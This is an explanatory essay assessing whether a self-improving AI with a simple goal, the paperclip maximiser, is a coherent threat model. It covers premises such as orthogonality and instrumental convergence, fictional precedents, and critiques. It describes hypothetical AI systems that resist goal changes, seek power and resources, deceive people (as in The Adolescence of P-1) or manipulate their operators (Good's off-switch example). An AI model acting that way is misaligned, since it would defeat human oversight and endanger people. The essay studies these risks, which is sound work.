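# Whether a Self-Improving AI with a Simple Goal Is a Coherent Threat Model

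## The threat model and the terms it uses

Many discussions of the dangers of artificial intelligence feature a hypothetical self-improving AI with a simple goal. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In this thought experiment, the AI becomes far more intelligent than any human, resists every attempt to change its goal, and turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes the case briefly and attributes the outcome to a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals.

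Paperclips stand for any trivial goal, such as counting grains of sand. Some critics find it absurd that such a powerful mind would have such a goal, since a machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity should also be intelligent enough to see that paperclips are not worth the trouble. Defenders answer that intelligence and goals are separate matters. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, so it helps to consider each claim separately.

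### What a threat model is

A threat model describes what could cause harm, by what steps, and under what assumptions. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) compares the work to NASA's planning for space missions, where planners look for failures that are plausible enough to deserve attention and don't have to prove that any of them will happen. A threat model can also be conditional, describing what would follow if certain claims about the future were true. Bales's own model, in which many smaller harms from AI make one another worse, assumes that no insatiable agent like the paperclip maximiser will appear.

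In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah splits a threat model into a development model, which describes how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which describes how that system then causes a catastrophe. Shah finds a risk model for the single-minded maximiser, which would make plans that call for power, survival and resources, but offers no development model for it. Much of the dispute over paperclip maximisers is about how people would come to build one.

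### The six premises

The threat model rests on six premises.

- P1: An AI system can become superintelligent, for instance by improving itself.
- P2: Such a system can have a simple final goal with no moral content.
- P3: The system keeps that goal as it improves.
- P4: The goal gives the system reason to gain resources and to protect itself.
- P5: The system would act on that reason to the point of disempowering humanity.
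- P6: The methods by which people really build AI can produce such a system.

In P1, a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to lead to even better ones, because it could design better hardware and rewrite its own source code. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which each improved version makes the next. P1 does not depend on this process, because a system that human researchers made superintelligent by ordinary work would also satisfy the premise.

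P2 follows from the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, which Bostrom (2012) called the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. P3 is a claim about goal preservation, in which an agent acts to keep its current final goal from being changed. P4 applies the instrumental convergence thesis, from the same paper, according to which agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means.

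In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) explains why P4 and P5 need separate defences, though they look like one claim. Thorstad could use money to reach many goals but also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law, so it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest. Likewise, an agent may not pursue power that would be useful to it, and an agent that pursues some power may stop far short of disempowering everyone else. A pure paperclip maximiser has no competing concerns to hold it back, so P5 is easiest to defend for an agent with a very simple goal, and the argument depends on P2 more than it first seems to.

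According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a tendency to seek power could lead to catastrophe only if developers find it hard to remove reliably before releasing a system, and if superhuman agents that seek power are capable of catastrophic harm.

Other writers divide the ground differently. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The best-known long version also has six premises, but they are not the six above. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that by 2070:

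1. it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for them;
2. there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them;
3. it will be much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that do and still look attractive to deploy;
4. some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage;
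5. this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power;
6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith puts little weight on recursive self-improvement and tries to avoid relying on the idea of a maximiser, and nothing in the list requires a simple goal. Someone can therefore reject the paperclip maximiser and still accept Carlsmith's argument, and refuting P1, P2 or P3 does not refute every worry about power-seeking AI.

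### Final goals, instrumental goals and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. Häggström (2021) calls this a stepping stone in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. For the paperclip maximiser, paperclips are the final goal, while steel, electricity and staying switched on are instrumental.

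An agent can have an instrumental goal without any urge or feeling. Bostrom points out that people have a reason to file tax returns but no drive to do so. The same thing can also be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most humans value their own survival for its own sake, whereas a program might act to stay running only because it has to run to make paperclips. P4 therefore does not require anyone to program a desire to survive into the machine.

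To reason about such agents exactly, theorists borrow from decision theory. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, a higher number meaning that the agent prefers it. Since an agent seldom knows what its acts will lead to, it has to weigh each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the act, and U(o) is its utility.

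The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. A walker who takes the umbrella stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which has utility 5. A walker who leaves it at home gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and unencumbered, the order of preference would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order.

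A maximiser is an agent that picks whatever action it expects to yield the most utility, with no point at which it has enough. The paperclip maximiser's utility function, U(o), could be as simple as the number of paperclips in outcome o. A world with a flourishing humanity and a million paperclips then ranks below a lifeless world with a million and one. This ranking involves no hatred of people, since the function counts only paperclips. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains the link to P4: an agent that wants things to go a certain way has reason to control whatever gives it leverage over them, potentially every resource in the universe.

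Expected utility theory is primarily an account of how agents should choose. It often fails to describe how people do choose, and Thorstad notes that many arguments about AI simply assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them in roughly this sense.

### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

The threat model depends on a narrower sense of "intelligent" than the everyday one, which can suggest wisdom or good judgement about what is worth doing. Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On either definition, a highly intelligent agent can have a worthless goal.

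The range of environments matters as much as the level of skill. A program that beats every human at the board game Go cannot threaten anyone, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. A system that satisfies P1 must handle laboratories, markets and human opponents.

Müller and Cannon argue that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The claim about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, of the kind humans have but greater, while the claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve a goal that someone else has set. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think beyond the board and realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They argue that such a program should also be able to ask whether winning at Go matters, and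 that any line between the two thoughts seems arbitrary.

Häggström replies that both premises need intelligence only in the sense of skill at reaching goals. The paperclip maximiser can think about anything humans can think about, including ethics, but it does all of its thinking to increase the number of paperclips. Häggström can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. The argument can therefore use one definition throughout, which answers the charge that it shifts the meaning of "intelligence". Defining intelligence this way does not settle whether an agent with such wide skill would reconsider its goal, which is a substantive question about P2 and P3. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

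### Three ways to be coherent

Calling the threat model coherent may mean that it is free of contradiction, so that P1 to P5 could all be true of one system. It may mean that such a system could be built with real computers and real engineering. Or it may mean that such a system is likely, given what developers know, want and decide. A likely system must be buildable, and a buildable system must be free of contradiction, so proving a contradiction would refute the threat model in all three senses. But proving that the system cannot be built would not show that its description is contradictory, and arguing that it is unlikely to be built would not show that it is impossible to build.

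AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal goal-seeking agent, shows that one of the first two claims can hold without the other. The definition is exact and, as Müller and Cannon agree, gives the agent no way to revise its goal. But no computer could run AIXI, because it would have to weigh every program that might describe its environment. Bostrom makes a similar distinction in a footnote to the orthogonality thesis, where he says that nearly any combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, but that this does not make it easy to give a superintelligent system a chosen goal.

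People who object that the threat is unlikely often grant that it is possible. *Where I'm at with AI risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a superintelligence could have a simple, dumb goal. But it doubts that an AI would acquire aims that allow for killing everyone, because doing so would presumably earn a massive penalty during training. If this doubt is sound, it counts against P6 but not P2. Thorstad raises a related objection to examples in which a machine takes a crude instruction literally, which is that nobody has shown that a superintelligent system would need to receive its goals in so primitive a form.

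P6 is the claim that existing methods can produce such a system. This is stronger than the claim that the system is buildable, meaning that some conceivable method could produce it, and weaker than the claim that it is likely, meaning that existing methods probably will.

Rebutting an argument is also different from refuting its conclusion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes this point about Thorstad's earlier work and that of another critic, Gallow. Both find a lack of support for the claim that power-seeking is a default tendency strong enough to threaten catastrophe, but neither makes a full case that the claim is false.

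Likelihood, unlike contradiction, is a matter of degree, and a threat model can deserve attention without being a forecast. Carlsmith first estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070, through the steps of the longer argument, at about 5%, and in 2022 raised the estimate to more than 10%. Both figures make the catastrophe improbable, but Carlsmith still calls the chance "disturbingly substantive".

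### Two other meanings of "coherence"

Writers on AI also use "coherence" to describe agents and models, in senses that have little to do with whether a threat model is internally consistent.

In decision theory, an agent is coherent if its preferences are consistent, meaning that they obey the axioms of expected utility theory. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists the basic axioms as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two options leaves the preference between them unchanged. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of one, however small, would decide the agent's preference. *There are no coherence theorems*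 sets out John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an observer can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four such axioms.

The theorem doesn't limit what the agent can want, so someone devoted to famine relief can satisfy the axioms just as a paperclip maximiser can. The theorem also doesn't describe what goes on inside the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that an agent whose choices fit a utility function need not actually have one.

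In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure the error-incoherence of AI models. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes between attempts. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1. The score doesn't measure how often a model fails. For example, a model with a total error of 0.20, of which 0.05 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 0.25. A better model with a total error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 0.8.

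A paperclip maximiser would score close to 0, because nearly all its errors, by its makers' standards, would favour making paperclips. A low score alone would not show that a system has a goal, since a calculator with a faulty constant also repeats its mistake. High scores in real models would be evidence about P6, the premise on what present methods produce, but would not settle whether the idea of a paperclip maximiser is contradictory.

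## Runaway machines and single-minded optimisers in fiction and thought experiments

The paperclip maximiser combines two older kinds of story. In one, a machine escapes human control by becoming more intelligent than its makers. In the other, a servant carries out a single order too well. For a long time, writers did not give the intelligent machines trivial goals or the obedient servants much intelligence.

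### Machines that outgrow their makers

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned that people were building their own successors and called for the destruction of every machine, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about catastrophic risk from AI. Pulp magazines later published stories with the same warning. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), which *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* summarises, machines learn to design their own offspring and humans die out.

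John W. Campbell's science fiction story *The Last Evolution* (1932) follows machines that build better machines. In the year 2538, machines do all the work for the two million people still alive. When aliens invade, the machines pool their knowledge in a new machine, F-1, which they finish in a day. F-1 builds F-2, which runs on a stronger source of energy and promptly dissolves F-1 because its own type is better. F-2 then tries to make a being of pure force. The first attempt calls F-2 inefficient and attacks it, so F-2 destroys it. The second sends the invaders home, but by then only two humans are left. The machines fight for humanity throughout, so the story has runaway self-improvement with no narrow goal and almost no hostility.

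Campbell's "The Machine" (1935) is gentler still. A human-like race has a thinking machine make better versions of itself, and the result meets their every need. They grow helpless and begin to worship it, so it leaves the planet for their own good.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought the idea into the scientific literature in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and argued that it would design still better machines in an "intelligence explosion". He argued that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was hopeful about this, and flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* points out that his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a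 machine early.

The definition gives the machine no particular goal, but Good worried about goals elsewhere. In a 1959 text quoted in the timeline, Good wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 Good explained why an off-switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, favour older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should monitor the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians.

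Fiction became darker in the same years. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent defence computers, and the American one improves itself until it can take control of the planet. Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, becomes intelligent, concludes that all people are a threat to it and starts a nuclear war. Most people probably picture Skynet when they hear that AI might destroy humanity. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, it treats people as enemies.

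### Servants that carry out one order too well

In the old tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away. He doesn't know the spell to stop it, and it nearly drowns him before the master returns. The broom keeps carrying water because its order had no stopping point, and it does so without ill will or any real intelligence.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener uses the tale to warn about real machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before anyone realises that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could sacrifice the country's survival to win on points if the rules of the game differ from what the country wants. Wiener also retells "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man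 wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

Wiener's argument relies on the speed of machines rather than on magic. Machines act faster than people can follow, so by the time their owners understand what is going wrong, it may be too late to intervene. The owners therefore need to be sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This matters even if the machine is no more intelligent than a human. Wiener's example is the draughts programs of the time, which could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

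Wiener raises a different worry in the same paper. Slave owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener thought nobody could fully have both. A clever Greek slave must often have controlled a duller Roman master, and more capable machines might do the same. The paperclip maximiser needs both the slave's cleverness and the bottle factory's literal obedience. Each of Wiener's examples has only one of these features, since the factory is not clever and the slave does not follow orders literally.

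Two stories from the 1940s and 1950s show machines causing harm by following their orders. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines have a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist. Their goal is benevolent, which suggests that an instruction can go wrong even when its goal is not trivial. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories built before a nuclear war go on producing goods and using up raw materials, although the survivors want them to stop. At the end, a factory launches seeds that will grow into more factories, some of them into space. This closely resembles the paperclip maximiser's expansion, except that the factories copy themselves and do not become superintelligent.

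### Where the stories meet, and a counter-case

In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that can learn to break into computer systems uses them to spread. It then finds ways to improve its own intelligence, starts to pursue survival and resources, and fakes its own death to gain strength in secret. The program nearly fits the later threat model, since it has a narrow original function, improves itself, and develops instrumental goals that nobody asked for.

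The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined the opposite outcome in "Golem XIV", which nworbmot's *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* dates to 1973. The American military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its strategy. One of them, Golem XIV, has no interest in strategy, lectures humans about their nature and its own, and finally falls silent. If superior minds generally behaved like this, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would eventually lose interest in paperclips.

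The story doesn't show that Golem abandoned a final goal, though. Its builders meant it for strategy, but it may never have valued strategy for its own sake. Golem could be a counterexample to P3 (that the system keeps its goal as it improves), or its builders may simply have failed to install the goal they intended.

### Minsky's machine and the paperclip maximiser

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested a case that became a standard example. An AI program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, finds its computers inadequate and takes over the Earth's resources to build more powerful ones. In Bostrom's version, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible.

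The machine in Minsky's example tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unlike maximising paperclips, this is a worthwhile goal, so the danger cannot come from the goal being silly. The machine could also complete its task, whereas a paperclip maximiser never has enough paperclips. Minsky's machine doesn't have to redesign its own mind, since more hardware would be enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentioned paperclips in a March 2003 post to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. The post described hostile AIs with none of the qualities people might admire in a successor, only computational intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips. He added that this seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole moral outlook. Bostrom's paper of the same year gave the case its familiar form. In *Superintelligence*,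 the AI runs a factory and its final goal is to maximise paperclip production, so the example is much like Wiener's bottle factory.

Yudkowsky later complained that many readers had missed the point by taking the lesson to be that people should word their orders more carefully. In the intended case, nobody asks for paperclips. The makers try to give the AI another goal, but it learns an arbitrary one instead, which it can best satisfy by filling space with tiny molecular shapes. These might happen to look like paperclips, but Yudkowsky now prefers to call them "squiggles", which doesn't suggest a factory or a customer. The difference matters for P6, the claim that present methods could produce such a system. Better wording might prevent the bottle-factory mistake, but it would not help if the system had learned a goal that its instructions never mentioned.

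| Case | Does it improve itself? | Does it have one goal? | Is it hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorcerer's apprentice (the broom) | No | Yes, carrying water | No |
| "The Last Evolution" (1932) | Yes | No | No, apart from one failed successor |
| "The Machine" (1935) | Yes | At first, improving itself | No |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | No | Yes, serving and protecting people | No, but it harms those who resist |
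| "Autofac" (1955) | No, it copies itself | Yes, producing goods | No |
| Wiener's bottle factory (1960) | No | Yes, maximum output | No |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine (1965) | Yes | Left open | Left open |
| *Colossus* (1966) | Yes | A broad one, defence | It rules by force |
| "Golem XIV" (1973) | Hinted at | No, it ignores its assigned purpose | No |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | Yes | At first, spreading | It deceives people and turns on them |
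| Skynet (1984) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minsky's machine | Not necessarily | Yes, one proof | No |
| Paperclip or squiggle maximiser (2003) | Yes, in the usual telling | Yes | No |

### The Riemann hypothesis after November 2026

AI has since helped to solve the problem Minsky's machine was working on, the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed.

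The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, confirmed the proof the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the work took about six weeks. Alpöge chose the general direction, while Claude proposed and developed arguments and took on more of the work over time. Alpöge does not yet understand all of Claude's arguments.

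This removes one supposition from Minsky's story. Proving the Riemann hypothesis did not require a planet's worth of computers, and an AI system could help without seizing anything. The system also had very great mathematical ability, yet people could direct it towards a chosen problem. That is some reason to doubt that such ability would arrive together with a single-minded drive to use it.

But the proof doesn't test Minsky's argument, which applies only to a machine that has the proof as its only goal, lacks the resources to find it, and is free to acquire more. Claude was working under a mathematician's direction and had enough resources. None of the accounts suggests that the proof was its only final goal. A defender of the thought experiment can also substitute a harder problem without changing the rest of the argument.

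Yudkowsky sees the proof as a warning for a different reason. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky calls the hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI, and compares the result to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI takes this possibility seriously but also suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. A model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This disagreement is about P1, the premise that AI can become superintelligent, and has no direct bearing on what goals such a system would have.

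### The charge that the fear comes from fiction

Because the threat model features in so many stories, critics can dismiss it as fiction. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told the podcast host Yascha Mounk in 2026 that existential risk from AI is "a made-up risk" that is "mainly there because of science fiction". He compares it to an alien landing, which nobody can rule out but few people worry about, though he agrees that AI products can do a lot of damage. An essay in Persuasion likewise calls runaway superintelligence a persistent trope of science fiction.

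Philip Ball's essay in Prospect traces the tale of the runaway machine from *Frankenstein* (1818) and Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) through Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.* (1920) to Skynet. Ball argues that the AI industry has exploited this history to set the terms of debate. In his account, the public is ready to believe in very powerful machines, and the companies that build them gain authority from that belief, while harms that AI already does, such as job losses and the theft of intellectual property, get less attention. This argument could be true even if the threat were real, because it concerns why people find the threat believable and who benefits when they do.

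The usual reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction discussed the intelligence explosion, and remarked that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Burden and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, describe the problem of aligning AI with human aims as a refinement of concerns in *Frankenstein*, Butler and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, updated for modern technology.

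The reply is sound but limited. Someone who believes in the threat only because films have made it familiar should become less confident on noticing this. Stories need conflict, so writers have reason to invent dangerous machines whether or not such machines are likely. The long history of the theme therefore isn't evidence for the threat either. The premises need support from arguments like Wiener's, which would be just as good if the stories had never been written.

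The charge also fits some versions of the fear better than others. The Persuasion essay attacks the idea that AI systems will develop their own goals and come to see humanity as a nuisance to exterminate. That fairly describes Skynet, but not the paperclip maximiser, which keeps its original goal and bears people no ill will.

Stories about AI takeover could make the threat somewhat more likely. Mounk mentioned to Kaplan an argument that AI systems learn from text that includes decades of science fiction, and may pick up from its plots an idea of how machines like them are supposed to behave.

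## The orthogonality thesis on intelligence and goals

P2, the premise that a superintelligent system can have a simple final goal with no moral content, rests on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom explains the thesis with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. The axes are at right angles, so an agent's intelligence can vary without its final goals changing, and vice versa. Writers have since used the name for several claims, some much stronger than Bostrom's.

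### Three versions of the thesis

- Possibility: for more or less any final goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that has it.
- Equal difficulty: such an agent is no harder to build than an equally intelligent agent with a different goal, apart from any difficulty in achieving the goal itself.
- Equal likelihood: a highly intelligent agent is as likely to have one goal as another, so its intelligence tells us nothing about what it wants.

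Bostrom defends the claim that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, also defends a strong form of the thesis, which says that creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal involves no extra difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. It imagines aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no intellectual difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips for them, and an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should do at least as well. The strong form would be false if the agent needed a mental defect to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and that defect limited its intelligence.

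The possibility claim supports only P2. Equal difficulty would also help connect P2 to P1, because a single-minded agent could then become superintelligent as easily as any other. P6 is about what existing methods produce, so only something like equal likelihood would bear on it directly. Even that would imply only that an AI will probably end up with some goal its makers didn't choose. The goal is very unlikely to be making paperclips, because that is one of a vast number of possible goals.

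Few people defend the claim that all goals are equally likely when it is stated plainly. Arbital limits the thesis to which designs are possible and leaves aside which ones researchers would want to build. Bostrom writes that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values, so he does not treat all goals alike. The claim that all goals are equally difficult to build into an AI has both defenders and well-informed doubters. The claim that such designs are possible has much wider support, and even *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay that attacks the stronger claims, concedes it entirely.

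Some objections to "the orthogonality thesis" therefore target a claim that its defenders don't make. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects the "practical version" because anyone who accepted it could no longer regard education as a means of moral improvement. But education could make most people morally better even if a brilliant villain were still possible. Aaronson's point counts against the claim that high intelligence is equally likely to accompany any goal, but not against the claim that it can accompany any goal.

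### Hume's argument

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that reason can show people how to get what they want but cannot give them their ultimate wants. He wrote that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. He also noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. For example, "I ought to go outside" follows from "It is sunny outside" only if sunshine is worth having.

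If Hume is right, an AI could come to believe that paperclips are worthless and still keep making them. This answers the natural objection that enough intelligence would bring that belief, and with it a change of motive. Arbital suggests that a paperclip maximiser might not even need an opinion on whether paperclips are worth anything. It has to work out how many paperclips each action would lead to and which action leads to the most, and both are questions of fact. It would take people apart for their atoms without considering the value of human life, so it wouldn't be disagreeing with them about that value.

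Philosophers dispute Hume's theory, so Bostrom tries not to depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains normally, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, because the man could still plan superbly, and planning makes an agent powerful.

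According to Hume's argument, some part of a mind makes it prefer curing cancer to making paperclips, so a mind with a different part there could prefer paperclips. The same reasoning would seem to allow brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital accepts that a loose version of the argument has this flaw, but replies that false beliefs and odd preferences have different effects. An engineer with false arithmetic will build bad bridges, while one with odd preferences can still build good ones. This reply needs some demonstration that preferences leave the rest of an agent's thinking intact.

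*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* accepts that Hume's argument is strong for the final goal but finds it weak for the process of pursuing that goal. This objection bears more on P5, how far an agent would go for its goal, than on P2.

### Swapping the utility function

The constructive argument is meant to provide the demonstration by describing such an agent. Suppose an AI has forecast the results of three projects and has enough money for one.

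- A paperclip factory has a 0.9 chance of making 10 million paperclips, and otherwise makes none.
- A clinic has a 0.8 chance of treating 5,000 patients, and otherwise treats none.
- A power station would supply existing factories and hospitals. It has a 0.5 chance of running at full power, which would allow 12 million more paperclips and 6,000 more patients, and a 0.5 chance of running poorly, which would allow 2 million and 1,000.

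One utility function counts paperclips in millions, and the other counts patients in thousands. The AI picks the action with the highest expected utility.

| Action | Expected utility, counting paperclips | Expected utility, counting patients |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| Clinic | 0 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Power station | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 |

The AI builds the factory if it has the paperclip function and the clinic if it has the patient function. Swapping the functions reverses the whole ranking, but the forecasts, the probabilities and the rule for choosing stay the same. Better forecasting helps equally with either function. If the AI learns that the power station is certain to run at full power, the station scores 12 on one function and 6 on the other, and becomes the best choice on both.

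In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, both as idealisations like AIXI and as physically possible machines. He also argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can give it a very wide range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

Some AI designs can't be given every goal. Arbital notes that a version of AIXI can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to make it care about diamonds out in the world. This doesn't refute the claim that an agent could have any goal, which requires only one suitable design for each goal. But the designs that do accept any utility function need enormous amounts of computation. As of early 2017, according to Arbital, the best designs for agents that can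 reason about themselves needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. Arbital argues that practical versions should also be possible, because nobody has given a reason why efficient shortcuts should exist for an agent that values happiness but not for one that values paperclips.

In the discussion below the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano was not persuaded. Christiano said that the only robust argument concerns agents with unlimited computing power and does not address efficiency. A system whose only goal is to expand its own influence might have an advantage, because a system with any other goal must keep working to hold its internal processes to that goal. Christiano thought this disadvantage was more likely to affect systems pursuing human values than systems making paperclips, so it could be bad for people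 if some goals are harder to pursue than others.

The handicap might not matter much. Christiano imagines two projects racing to take over the world, with productivity that varies randomly by about a factor of two. A project with a 5% disadvantage would still have about a 48% chance of being more productive than the other.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* expects a much larger handicap. As a paperclip maximiser's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep translating "paperclip", a rough human category, into new terms. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake don't have to do this, so they should win in the long run. The essay doesn't estimate the size of this handicap, so it is hard to say whether it would decide a contest. The essay also concedes that one agent might defeat all its rivals before competition could eliminate it, and calls this the real crux.

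*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to separating intelligence from values. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect familiar motives in animals. Bostrom had already accepted this for intelligent aliens, which would presumably have evolved too, but argued that an artificial mind need not share any of those motives. The objection may bear on P6 if training resembles evolution in the relevant way, but the fact that minds have so far arisen through evolution doesn't rule out other kinds.

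### Goals that do not fit

The thesis covers "more or less any" goal, and the exceptions are worth checking in case paperclips turn out to be one of them.

Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Arbital also describes a goal that is consistent but hopeless to compute, which is to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's entire quantum state equal zero as often as possible. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a larger body of data in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. We wouldn't know where to start, however much the aliens offered to pay us. A paid human would fail just as surely as an AI that wanted the result for its own sake, because the difficulty is in the task.

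Goals that refer to the agent's own mind cause a different problem. Bostrom's example is an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid. Such a mind can exist, but it might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself. Arbital adds goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. Replacing an agent's goal with one like this changes its planner, because the goal is partly about the planner.

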